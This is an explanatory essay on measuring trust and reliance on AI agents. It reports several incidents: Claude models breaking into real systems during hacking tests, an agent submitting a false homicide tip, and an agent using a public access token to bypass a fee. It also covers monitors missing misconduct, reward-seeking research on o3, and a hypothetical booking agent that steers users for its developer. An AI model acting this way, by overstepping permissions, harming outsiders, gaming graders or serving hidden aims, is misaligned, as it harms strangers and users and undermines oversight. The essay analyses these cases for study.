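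Chatbots seem to be more persuasive when they conceal their intent to persuade, if the subject of the conversation is the same either way. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy issues where AI was known to be persuasive. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on every issue, by an estimated 2 percentage points or more.

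### When a hidden aim matters

Participants in the political experiment already had a view on the policy and had not asked the chatbot to change it. Sabour's participants and the physicians had asked for help with a particular decision, and the AI supplied much of the information they used to make it. An assistant's hidden aim therefore seems most dangerous when users seek its advice before deciding and cannot easily check that advice. Shopping, travel and medical decisions often fit that description better than political ones.

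An agent that acts for the user may not have to persuade her. Agent B can book the more expensive flight without changing her opinions about airlines. The weak effect of covert persuasion is little reassurance in that case, because the agent's influence comes from the choices she has delegated to it.

Users' ratings would have given a company poor warning of these problems. Flattery raised the ratings for quality, performance and morals. In the financial decisions Sabour studied, the plain hidden aim raised the rate of switching to a worse option by 33 percentage points, but lowered the share of people who found the assistant helpful by only 11 points. A company with no neutral assistant for comparison could easily miss that drop, and would probably be pleased that 87 per cent of its customers called the assistant helpful.

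## Agents that work with little supervision

In most of the experiments on flattery and hidden aims, people could read the advice before making the final decision themselves. People who hand an agent a whole task give up much of that chance to check first, because the agent acts before they have seen what it is doing.

### From single answers to whole tasks

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a week of meetings in four cities. The agent takes 200 steps, such as searching for fares and filling in forms, and she sees a finished itinerary. Approving each step would take her more than half an hour at ten seconds each, which may be most of the time she hoped to save. Since nearly every request would be harmless, she would probably soon approve them without reading. Even if she read every request, she would get none about a cheaper airline the agent hadn't searched, because it would ask for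 approval only of the steps it takes.

Handing a task to an agent also creates risks for other people. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent can send an email or delete a file itself. The person who receives the email may never have agreed to deal with an agent.

### How users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses detailed data to compare how newer and experienced users supervise Claude Code, an agent Anthropic sells that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead turn on automatic approval for all actions, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

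| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The newer users in the first row had completed fewer than 50 sessions and the experienced ones about 750. The median turn lasted 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

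Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### Habit or better supervision

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making agents safer.

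Some of the evidence fits this view well. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People would intervene less as an agent improved if their trust were warranted. The agent also supervises itself to some extent by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although it may not have stopped at the right moments.

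But the same figures could reflect growing habit. Automatic approval rises gradually with the number of sessions, as it would if people got tired of clicking. Jacovi and colleagues' causal test depends on whether users would return to approving steps if the agent got worse, which the study did not test. The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous because, as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. Anthropic adds that part of the change in approval may come from the default setting, since every user starts with manual approval and can only move away from it.

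Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). An attentive user can notice most such problems on the screen or in the finished code. Anthropic points out that software is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it. Experienced programmers therefore plausibly supervise an agent's competence quite well. The data are much weaker evidence that they would notice an agent doing something improper that helped it finish the job.

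### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during tests of hacking skill, where a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The usual safeguards against hacking were switched off, as is standard in such tests.

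| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, but stopped after concluding that they were real |
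| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The models were highly competent and worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours per run. Anthropic found no evidence that they had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to conceal what they had done. The models therefore differed from agent B, which sometimes serves its developer instead of its user. Anthropic wanted them to solve the exercise without attacking outsiders, but they pursued it with too little regard for the harm to those outsiders.

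Anthropic's first explanation was too generous. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. Its researchers then restarted the models from points in the record and changed the evidence they saw. This resembles Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, except that it examines the model's behaviour rather than the user's trust. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, clearer signs that it was real should have stopped the attack. Those signs made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

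Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless about harm. The internal research model's restraint may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

These results suggest that supervising an agent by reading its explanations is risky. The automatic monitors Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. The protections that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two of the three incidents Anthropic analysed in depth.

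The finding of no concealment covers only the four intrusions. In a separate test, the British government's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that these actions included creating fake online identities. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the models to avoid it. Its researchers were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic has also described simulated cases in which agents altered records or hid a code change, so it is not safe to assume that other agents will act as openly as those in the four intrusions did.

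### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents that occurred during easier work, in both testing and everyday use inside the company. Some occurred on US government websites. Anthropic considers these incidents much less severe than the intrusions and says they had minimal real-world impact.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the tip described a sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive,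 but not filling in forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7 and that the police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached them.

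Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, but a detective who read the tip could have wasted time on it regardless of the model's intent. Filling in a form takes little skill, so the incident is a poor example of high competence. It better illustrates how long an agent's mistake can go unnoticed when it harms a stranger.

In another incident, the agent showed more skill and its user probably benefited. Bot Mutiny also reports that Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it took an access token from a public dashboard run by a state agency. With this token it got data from the agency's database without paying the fee. If the researcher had looked only at the data, she would have had good reason to be pleased with the agent.

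Anthropic calls most of the behaviours in this report "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Users generally value persistence in an agent, and someone who sees only the finished work cannot tell whether the agent was patient or broke a rule.

### What training on visible results rewards

Training an agent to complete tasks carries much the same risk as training a chatbot on people's approval. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at many tasks. The grader may be a person, a program or another model, but it can reward only what it detects. If it checks only that a flight booking is valid, an agent that carelessly misses a cheaper fare scores as well as one that finds it.

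A model that tries to serve the user and a model that tries to please the grader will behave alike wherever the two want the same thing. A good record on such tasks is therefore weak evidence about which kind of model produced it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this precise:

odds after the record = odds before × P(record if it serves the user) / P(record if it serves the grader)

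Suppose a user thinks the odds are four to one that her agent tries to serve her rather than please the grader. If both kinds of agent are equally likely to make 95 valid bookings in 100 trips, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing that record leaves her odds at four to one. The same success rate over 10,000 trips wouldn't change them either. To learn more, she needs to see a case in which serving her and pleasing the grader require different actions.

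Højmark and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another, then examined which behavior it chose. Later versions chose the grader's more often. More training on scored tasks can therefore move a model's aims away from its users' wishes, even as the model gets better at those tasks. The result comes from one run of an older model, and safety training might reduce or prevent the effect.

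It also does not explain the break-ins. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training continued, and the company could not identify a single root cause. These models may have gone wrong in some way other than reward-seeking, which is only one way for competence and aims to diverge.

### What the models would have recorded

Nobody is known to have given the people running these tests an acceptance questionnaire. If someone had done so just before the incidents, the answers would probably have looked like this:

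| | Before the break-ins | Before the police tip |
|---|---|---|
| TAM | High usefulness, because the model could work on hard exercises for hours unaided | High usefulness, because the model could produce and complete many example tasks |
| UTAUT | High performance expectancy, with colleagues and equipment supporting its use | Much the same |
| Calibration score for completed tasks | Good, if testers correctly predicted how many exercises the model would solve | Good, if testers correctly predicted how many tasks it would complete |

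In TAM and UTAUT, the incidents would have changed nothing until someone heard about them. The police tip might even have improved the model's record, because a count of completed tasks would have included the form it found and submitted as a success. For 72 days, the testers' confidence in the model could have remained high and matched its measured performance.

A researcher could instead have calibrated trust against how often the model stayed within its permissions. That would have been a better measure, but until the model's first known violation, its record would have been perfect, and very high trust would have counted as calibrated.

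Specialists missed the problem too, so it would be unfair to blame the questionnaires alone. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one.

### How rare such incidents are

The strongest reply to these cases is that they are a tiny fraction of what agents do. After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. It thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In its usage study, only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. For most users, leaving a coding agent to work is probably sensible, and refusing to would waste a capable tool.

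The reply is valid but limited, because the rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from work in which the model had no chance to attack anyone.

| What was counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search of runs in which the model could have reached the internet | 3 incidents in 141,006 runs |
| UK test with internet access, all models | Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
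| UK test with internet access, Mythos 5 alone | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs |
| Anthropic's simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 | Severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs |
| The same exercise, two newer models | Severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs |

The first row comes from Anthropic's original disclosure in July, and the Mythos 5 figure in the UK test comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The high rates come from hacking exercises run without the usual safeguards, so they do not apply to ordinary tasks such as making a spreadsheet. But they suggest that an agent can behave well across a huge number of ordinary tasks and still behave badly in a particular kind of situation. The statistics project suggests that the concern extends beyond hacking exercises, although its consequences were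 much milder.

A user's own experience is little help in estimating a rare risk. Suppose an agent seriously harms a stranger once in every 10,000 sessions. Even a user who would notice every incident has a 93 per cent chance of seeing none in 750 sessions. But 400,000 sessions, about as many as Anthropic sampled for a later study of Claude Code, would produce around 40 incidents. The developer could find the pattern by searching many users' records, provided it knew what to look for. Anthropic missed one of the four intrusions in its first search because it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the agent had internet access.

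## Measuring reliance against the right answer

A user can trust an agent and go months without complaining while accepting bad work from it. Some researchers therefore measure behaviour by setting tasks whose right answers they already know, recording which AI outputs each person accepts, and counting the mistakes. This takes more effort than a questionnaire, but it compares the user's behaviour with the system's performance, which acceptance models and trust scales leave out.

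The simplest scores are two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

A researcher needs to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because anyone can avoid over-reliance by rejecting everything. A translator who rewrites every sentence of a machine translation removes all its errors but also discards the sentences that were fine.

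### Three ways to count the same decision

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that scored reliance on AI against the right answers. In 20 of them, people answered a question, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The experimenters disagreed about how to classify the results, and the review sorts their methods into three views.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
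|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Ten studies took the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final answer. Another ten took the appropriateness view and counted only cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first. The remaining two took the dominance view, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. In this view, someone the AI saved from a mistake shows "beneficial over-reliance", so a high rate of over-reliance can mean quite different things in different papers.

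Formulas for over-reliance also differ. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, instead of by all wrong outputs. Suppose a person initially disagrees with the AI 40 times, including all ten times it is wrong, and switches to its wrong answer five times. Her over-reliance rate is 50 per cent by the definition above and 12.5 per cent by theirs.

The evidence is also narrow. Twenty of the studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the measures come from classification tasks with one right answer, such as deciding whether a review is fake. An agent that plans a trip or writes a program can succeed in many ways, and few researchers have worked out how to score such tasks.

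### First answers and final answers

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They point out that if a doctor accepts a right diagnosis that she had already reached herself, her agreement does not show that she can recognise good advice. They therefore compare her first answer with her final one, using two ratios:

relative AI reliance = times she switches to right advice / times her first answer was wrong and the advice right

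relative self-reliance = times she keeps her right answer / times her first answer was right and the advice wrong

Suppose a radiologist checks 100 scans for fractures. On 20 scans her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. She switches to the AI's answer on 15 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 75 per cent. On ten other scans her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. She keeps her answer on four of them, so her relative self-reliance is 40 per cent. Overall she gains 15 right answers and loses six, which raises her accuracy by nine percentage points. That net gain does not show that she gave up six correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

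Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios in an experiment where 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw which words had influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
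| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlighted words seem to have made people more likely to accept right advice, but not much more likely to accept wrong advice. The increase for right advice only just reached significance (p = .05). Trust scores were almost the same, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change.

The low figures for relative AI reliance are weak evidence that people generally rely on AI too little. The AI was normally 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it would be right on only half of them. Each review had two possible answers, so the AI's advice was no better than a coin toss on average, and participants lost no accuracy on average by ignoring it.

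Schemmer and colleagues also assume that advisers increasingly share their users' goals. They contrast modern AI advisers with financial advisers who earn bonuses on what they sell, and acknowledge that the designer of such an adviser would not want customers to question its advice. Booking agent B has the same incentives as those financial advisers. A researcher could still use the ratios to expose it, but only by counting a more expensive flight as wrong advice, which B's developer has little reason to do.

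### Relying too often, or on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows an AI's advice from which cases she follows it on. This resolves a conflict in how to interpret people's mistakes. People who use AI advice often do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they should follow it more, but many of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

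Researchers compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often the user and the AI are each right. Suppose the user and the AI disagree 100 times. The AI is right 60 times and the user is right the other 40, and a careful reader of the screen could tell who is right each time.

| | Times the AI's answer is chosen | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always follows the AI | 100 | 60 |
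| Ideal user | 60 | 100 |
| Ideal user who has to follow the AI 70 times | 70 | 90 |
| Actual user | 70 | 70 |

Good judgment could add at most 40 right answers to the 60 she would get by always following the AI. She falls 30 short of the ideal. Following the AI ten times too often accounts for ten of those, because even an ideal user who had to do that would get only 90. The other 20 come from following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain:

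reliance loss = (100 − 90) / 40 = 25%

discrimination loss = (90 − 70) / 40 = 50%

Persuading her to trust the AI less would recover at most ten right answers. She would have to get better at recognising when the AI is wrong to recover the rest.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments this way. In one, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed its advice too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions.

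In another experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have scored barely higher than someone who always followed it. The experiment therefore could not have shown much benefit from human judgment. Guo and colleagues had to estimate the ideal score from the data, which can overstate it when every case is different, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

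In the booking example, the method separates two explanations for the same mistake. Suppose the user can find the best flight 80 times in 100 by herself, and her screen shows only the agent's choice. Even an ideal user could not pick out B's steered flights from that screen. But she would know that B finds the best flight only 65 times in 100, so when they disagreed she would usually overrule B, though she would usually follow A. The real user's mistake is relying on B too often, and she needs better information about B. If the screen also listed the other fares, her mistake would be a failure to discriminate, and paying more attention could correct it.

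### Sensitivity and bias

A reviewer may catch many errors because she recognises them, or because she rejects nearly everything. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI and look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

In this theory, every output arouses some amount of suspicion, and the reviewer rejects it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Bad outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for bad outputs and for good ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If H is the share of bad outputs she rejects and F is the share of good ones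 she rejects, the standard formulas, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. One reviewer might reject 84 per cent of bad outputs and 50 per cent of good ones, while another rejects 50 per cent of bad ones and 16 per cent of good ones. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling bad work from good. The first rejects more readily, with a c of about −0.5 compared with 0.5 for the second. If a manager told the second reviewer to be more suspicious, she might only reject more of everything, as the first does, without getting better at telling bad work from good.

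The theory also provides a way to measure trust from behaviour. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compares the thresholds a person uses for different outputs of a warning system. A customs officer who trusts his scanner will open a bag on the slightest suspicion if the scanner has flagged it, but will need a strong reason if it has not. A wider gap between his two thresholds means he gives the scanner more weight, so the gap measures how much he trusts it, but not whether that much trust is warranted.

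People do not automatically get the full benefit of a better system. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) found that people used a highly reliable aid far less efficiently than a much less reliable one.

### Scoring the two booking agents

Suppose the user approves or rejects each of the 100 flights that A and B propose. With each agent, she rejects four of the five visible errors and one good booking. The table scores A once and B twice, first by whether B chose the best flight and then only by whether the booking was valid.

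| | Agent A | Agent B, best flight | Agent B, valid booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Bad proposals accepted | 1 of 5 (20%) | 31 of 35 (89%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Good proposals rejected | 1 of 95 (1%) | 1 of 65 (2%) | 1 of 95 (1%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Measures that ignore the right answer cannot distinguish the two agents. The agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of decisions that match the system's, is 95 per cent for both. The over-reliance rate is 20 per cent for one agent and 89 per cent for the other, as long as the researcher counts a steered flight as a bad proposal.

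If the researcher checks only whether each booking is valid, B's scores are the same as A's. B's developer could truthfully publish the last column as proof that customers supervise its agent well. Scores of users' behaviour are better evidence than trust ratings only if the standard of correctness includes what the user cares about. Benk and Sokol argue that for many decisions, nobody can say which option is best. If that is true of the choice of flight, these scores have no firm basis.

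The user treated both agents the same way, so B's higher criterion in the middle column does not mean that she was more lenient with B. Her sensitivity of 1.0 is an average over two kinds of fault. She caught four of B's five visible errors but none of its 30 steered flights. She is as alert to a wrong date as ever but cannot detect steering, so a researcher should report each kind of fault separately.

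Five bad proposals is also a very small sample. If she had missed one more of A's, her over-reliance rate would have doubled to 40 per cent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction for small numbers, which adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total. Applied to her decisions, the correction lowers the sensitivities to 2.8 for A and 0.9 for B, but the comparison stays much the same.

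### When the agent does the whole task

Most of these methods assume that a person answers first, sees one piece of advice and then decides. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip has no first answer, so relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are undefined. A researcher could ask her to choose her own flight before seeing the agent's, but searching would change what she knows. She would probably notice that B's choice cost $40 more than hers, and she would score well on self-reliance. But when she delegates as usual, she doesn't search and accepts the more expensive flight.

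It is also unclear what counts as one decision. If an agent takes 200 steps and two are bad, a user who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time, even if one of the bad steps made the whole task fail. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026) describe how agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. They add that a seemingly simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. A careful user may therefore score low because the agent's work is impossible to review properly.

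The right answer may also be hard to determine later. By the time an auditor checks a flight, the other fares from that day may have disappeared, so the firm should save the search results whenever the agent books.

Checking also takes time, so accepting some bad work can be sensible. Suppose comparing fares takes the user three minutes per booking, her time is worth $60 an hour, and she thinks there is a one in ten chance that her agent steers like B. Checking all 100 bookings would cost her $300 and save her $1,200 if the agent steers like B, or $120 on average. She would be right not to check every booking, even though her over-reliance rate would be 89 per cent if her agent turned out to be B.

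### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting errors, because they then know the right answer in advance. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for two rounds of three small Python tasks. In each round, the agent's code for one task was correct, its code for another had a defect that the automatic checks detected, and its code for the third had a silent defect that they missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

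Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round. They then saw how their first three solutions had done, and fixed 51 per cent in the second round. Either the feedback or practice could explain the improvement, because every participant got both.

Participants left a silent defect in place in 43 cases, and in 79 per cent of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though part of the difference may be the time it took to repair the code. Better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

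The participants may also have stayed alert only briefly after seeing the agent fail. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they are a reason to doubt that one bad experience makes a user careful for long.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in agents' everyday work. An employer could give reviewers a break or retraining when they miss too many. It could also track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures, so a reviewer who knows her boss counts rejections can improve her figures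 by rejecting good work.

A planted error tests only for the kind of fault it contains. If the travel firm planted wrong dates, its employee would catch about four in five, but the firm would not learn whether she would catch steering. To test that, it would have to plant a flight identical to another but more expensive, and stop the purchase if she approved it. The firm would also need many planted errors, because with 40 of 50 caught, the margin of error would still be about 11 percentage points either way.

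### Sampled audits

Auditing a random sample can find faults that nobody planted, and it can be worthwhile even when checking every booking is not. If the user's firm compared ten of B's 100 flights with the other fares on sale at the time, it would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one that B had steered. At three minutes per flight, the audit would cost $30. With the same one in ten chance that the agent steers, the firm could expect to save about $117 over the next 100 trips by dropping the agent if the audit found steering.

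The sample should include proposals that the user rejected. If the firm audits only accepted bookings, it can estimate what share of them are bad (33 per cent for B and 1 per cent for A), but it cannot calculate either reliance rate, because it does not know what she turned down. Sampling also works better for common faults than for rare ones, which an audit of ten bookings would almost certainly miss.

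### Predictions that can be scored

A researcher can also ask a user to estimate, before each task, how likely the agent is to succeed. The user doesn't have to give her own answer first or approve individual steps, so this method suits an agent that works alone. It also expresses her trust as a number that the researcher can compare with the result.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used a similar method. They showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Participants estimated the quality of each prediction and rated how much they trusted it and how trustworthy it was. The researchers paid a bonus for accurate quality estimates, which gave people a reason to think carefully without rewarding high or low trust.

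Participants barely distinguished the three judgments, so asking people for an estimate may not make them think differently than asking them to rate their trust. Their calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because the researchers did not tell them the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

The way a researcher scores predictions affects whether people answer honestly. A common choice is the Brier score, a penalty of

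(p − o)²

where p is the predicted probability of success and o is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower is better. If the user really thinks the probability is q but reports p, the penalty she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when p equals q, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

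Suppose she predicts a 95 per cent chance that each agent will choose the best flight. Her average penalty is about 0.05 for A and 0.32 for B. If she learned that B's true rate was 65 per cent and predicted that every time, her penalty for B would fall to 0.23. Her predictions would then be right on average, but she still could not tell which of B's bookings were the best flights. If she also learned which airline was paying, and B booked that airline only when steering, she could predict 5 per cent for its flights and 95 per cent for the rest. Her penalty for B would then fall to 0.05, the same as for A.

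The method works only if someone checks whether each flight really was the best, and not just whether the ticket was valid.

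## Measuring whether the agent deserves trust

To find out whether trust is warranted, researchers have to measure the agent as well as its user. Competence is easier to measure than alignment, because researchers can give the agent the same tasks many times and check the results. To measure alignment, they have to find out what the agent does when the user's interests conflict with someone else's.

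### Reliability behind the average

Most tests of agents report the average share of tasks completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this average hides much of what a user needs to know. Suppose two agents each succeed 80 per cent of the time on the same 100 tasks. The steady agent completes the same 80 tasks on every attempt and always fails the other 20, so a user can learn which tasks not to give it. The erratic agent succeeds four times out of five on every task, so she can never tell when it will fail.

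Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve measures in all. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The main measure of consistency is

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.36. A task that an agent always fails counts as perfectly consistent, because the formula measures repeatability and not success. The other consistency measures cover whether the agent takes similar actions each time, in a similar order and at a similar cost.

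Robustness is a ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy

The changes are faults in the agent's tools, different data formats and reworded instructions. An agent scores 0.75 if its accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent when users write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Predictability concerns the agent's own stated confidence. The summary measure is 1 minus the Brier score, a penalty that can also be used to score a user's predictions. An agent that states 80 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.84. But because its confidence is the same on every task, it doesn't help a user decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often the agent is more confident in a success than in a failure.

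Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm that does:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters, but their safety score can hide them too. It counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so one high-severity violation in 100 tasks gives the same score, 0.99, as four low-severity ones. A buyer should therefore look at frequency and severity separately.

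They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions, and again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate faults.

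| | Question | Result for the 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Most coped with faults and new data formats, but many did worse with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Newer models were better calibrated, but their discrimination did not improve on GAIA |
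| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The evidence covers only these two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and a language model judged the rule violations. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. On the full set, agents looked more overconfident, partly because the answer key marked some confident, correct answers as wrong.

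These measures would have helped the travel firm choose between a steady agent and an erratic one, but they were not meant to detect disloyalty. Rabanser and colleagues exclude alignment from their definition and warn that a consistent, robust and calibrated agent can still pursue goals its user does not share. If booking agent B steered the same 30 trips to the paying airline on every attempt, it would have perfect outcome consistency on those trips, even if the researcher counted every one of those bookings as a failure.

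### Confidence that wins approval

A busy user might check only the bookings for which her agent reports low confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for their confidence after they had finished, when no approval depended on the answer. In practice, an agent may have to state its confidence before acting and get permission only if the figure is high enough.

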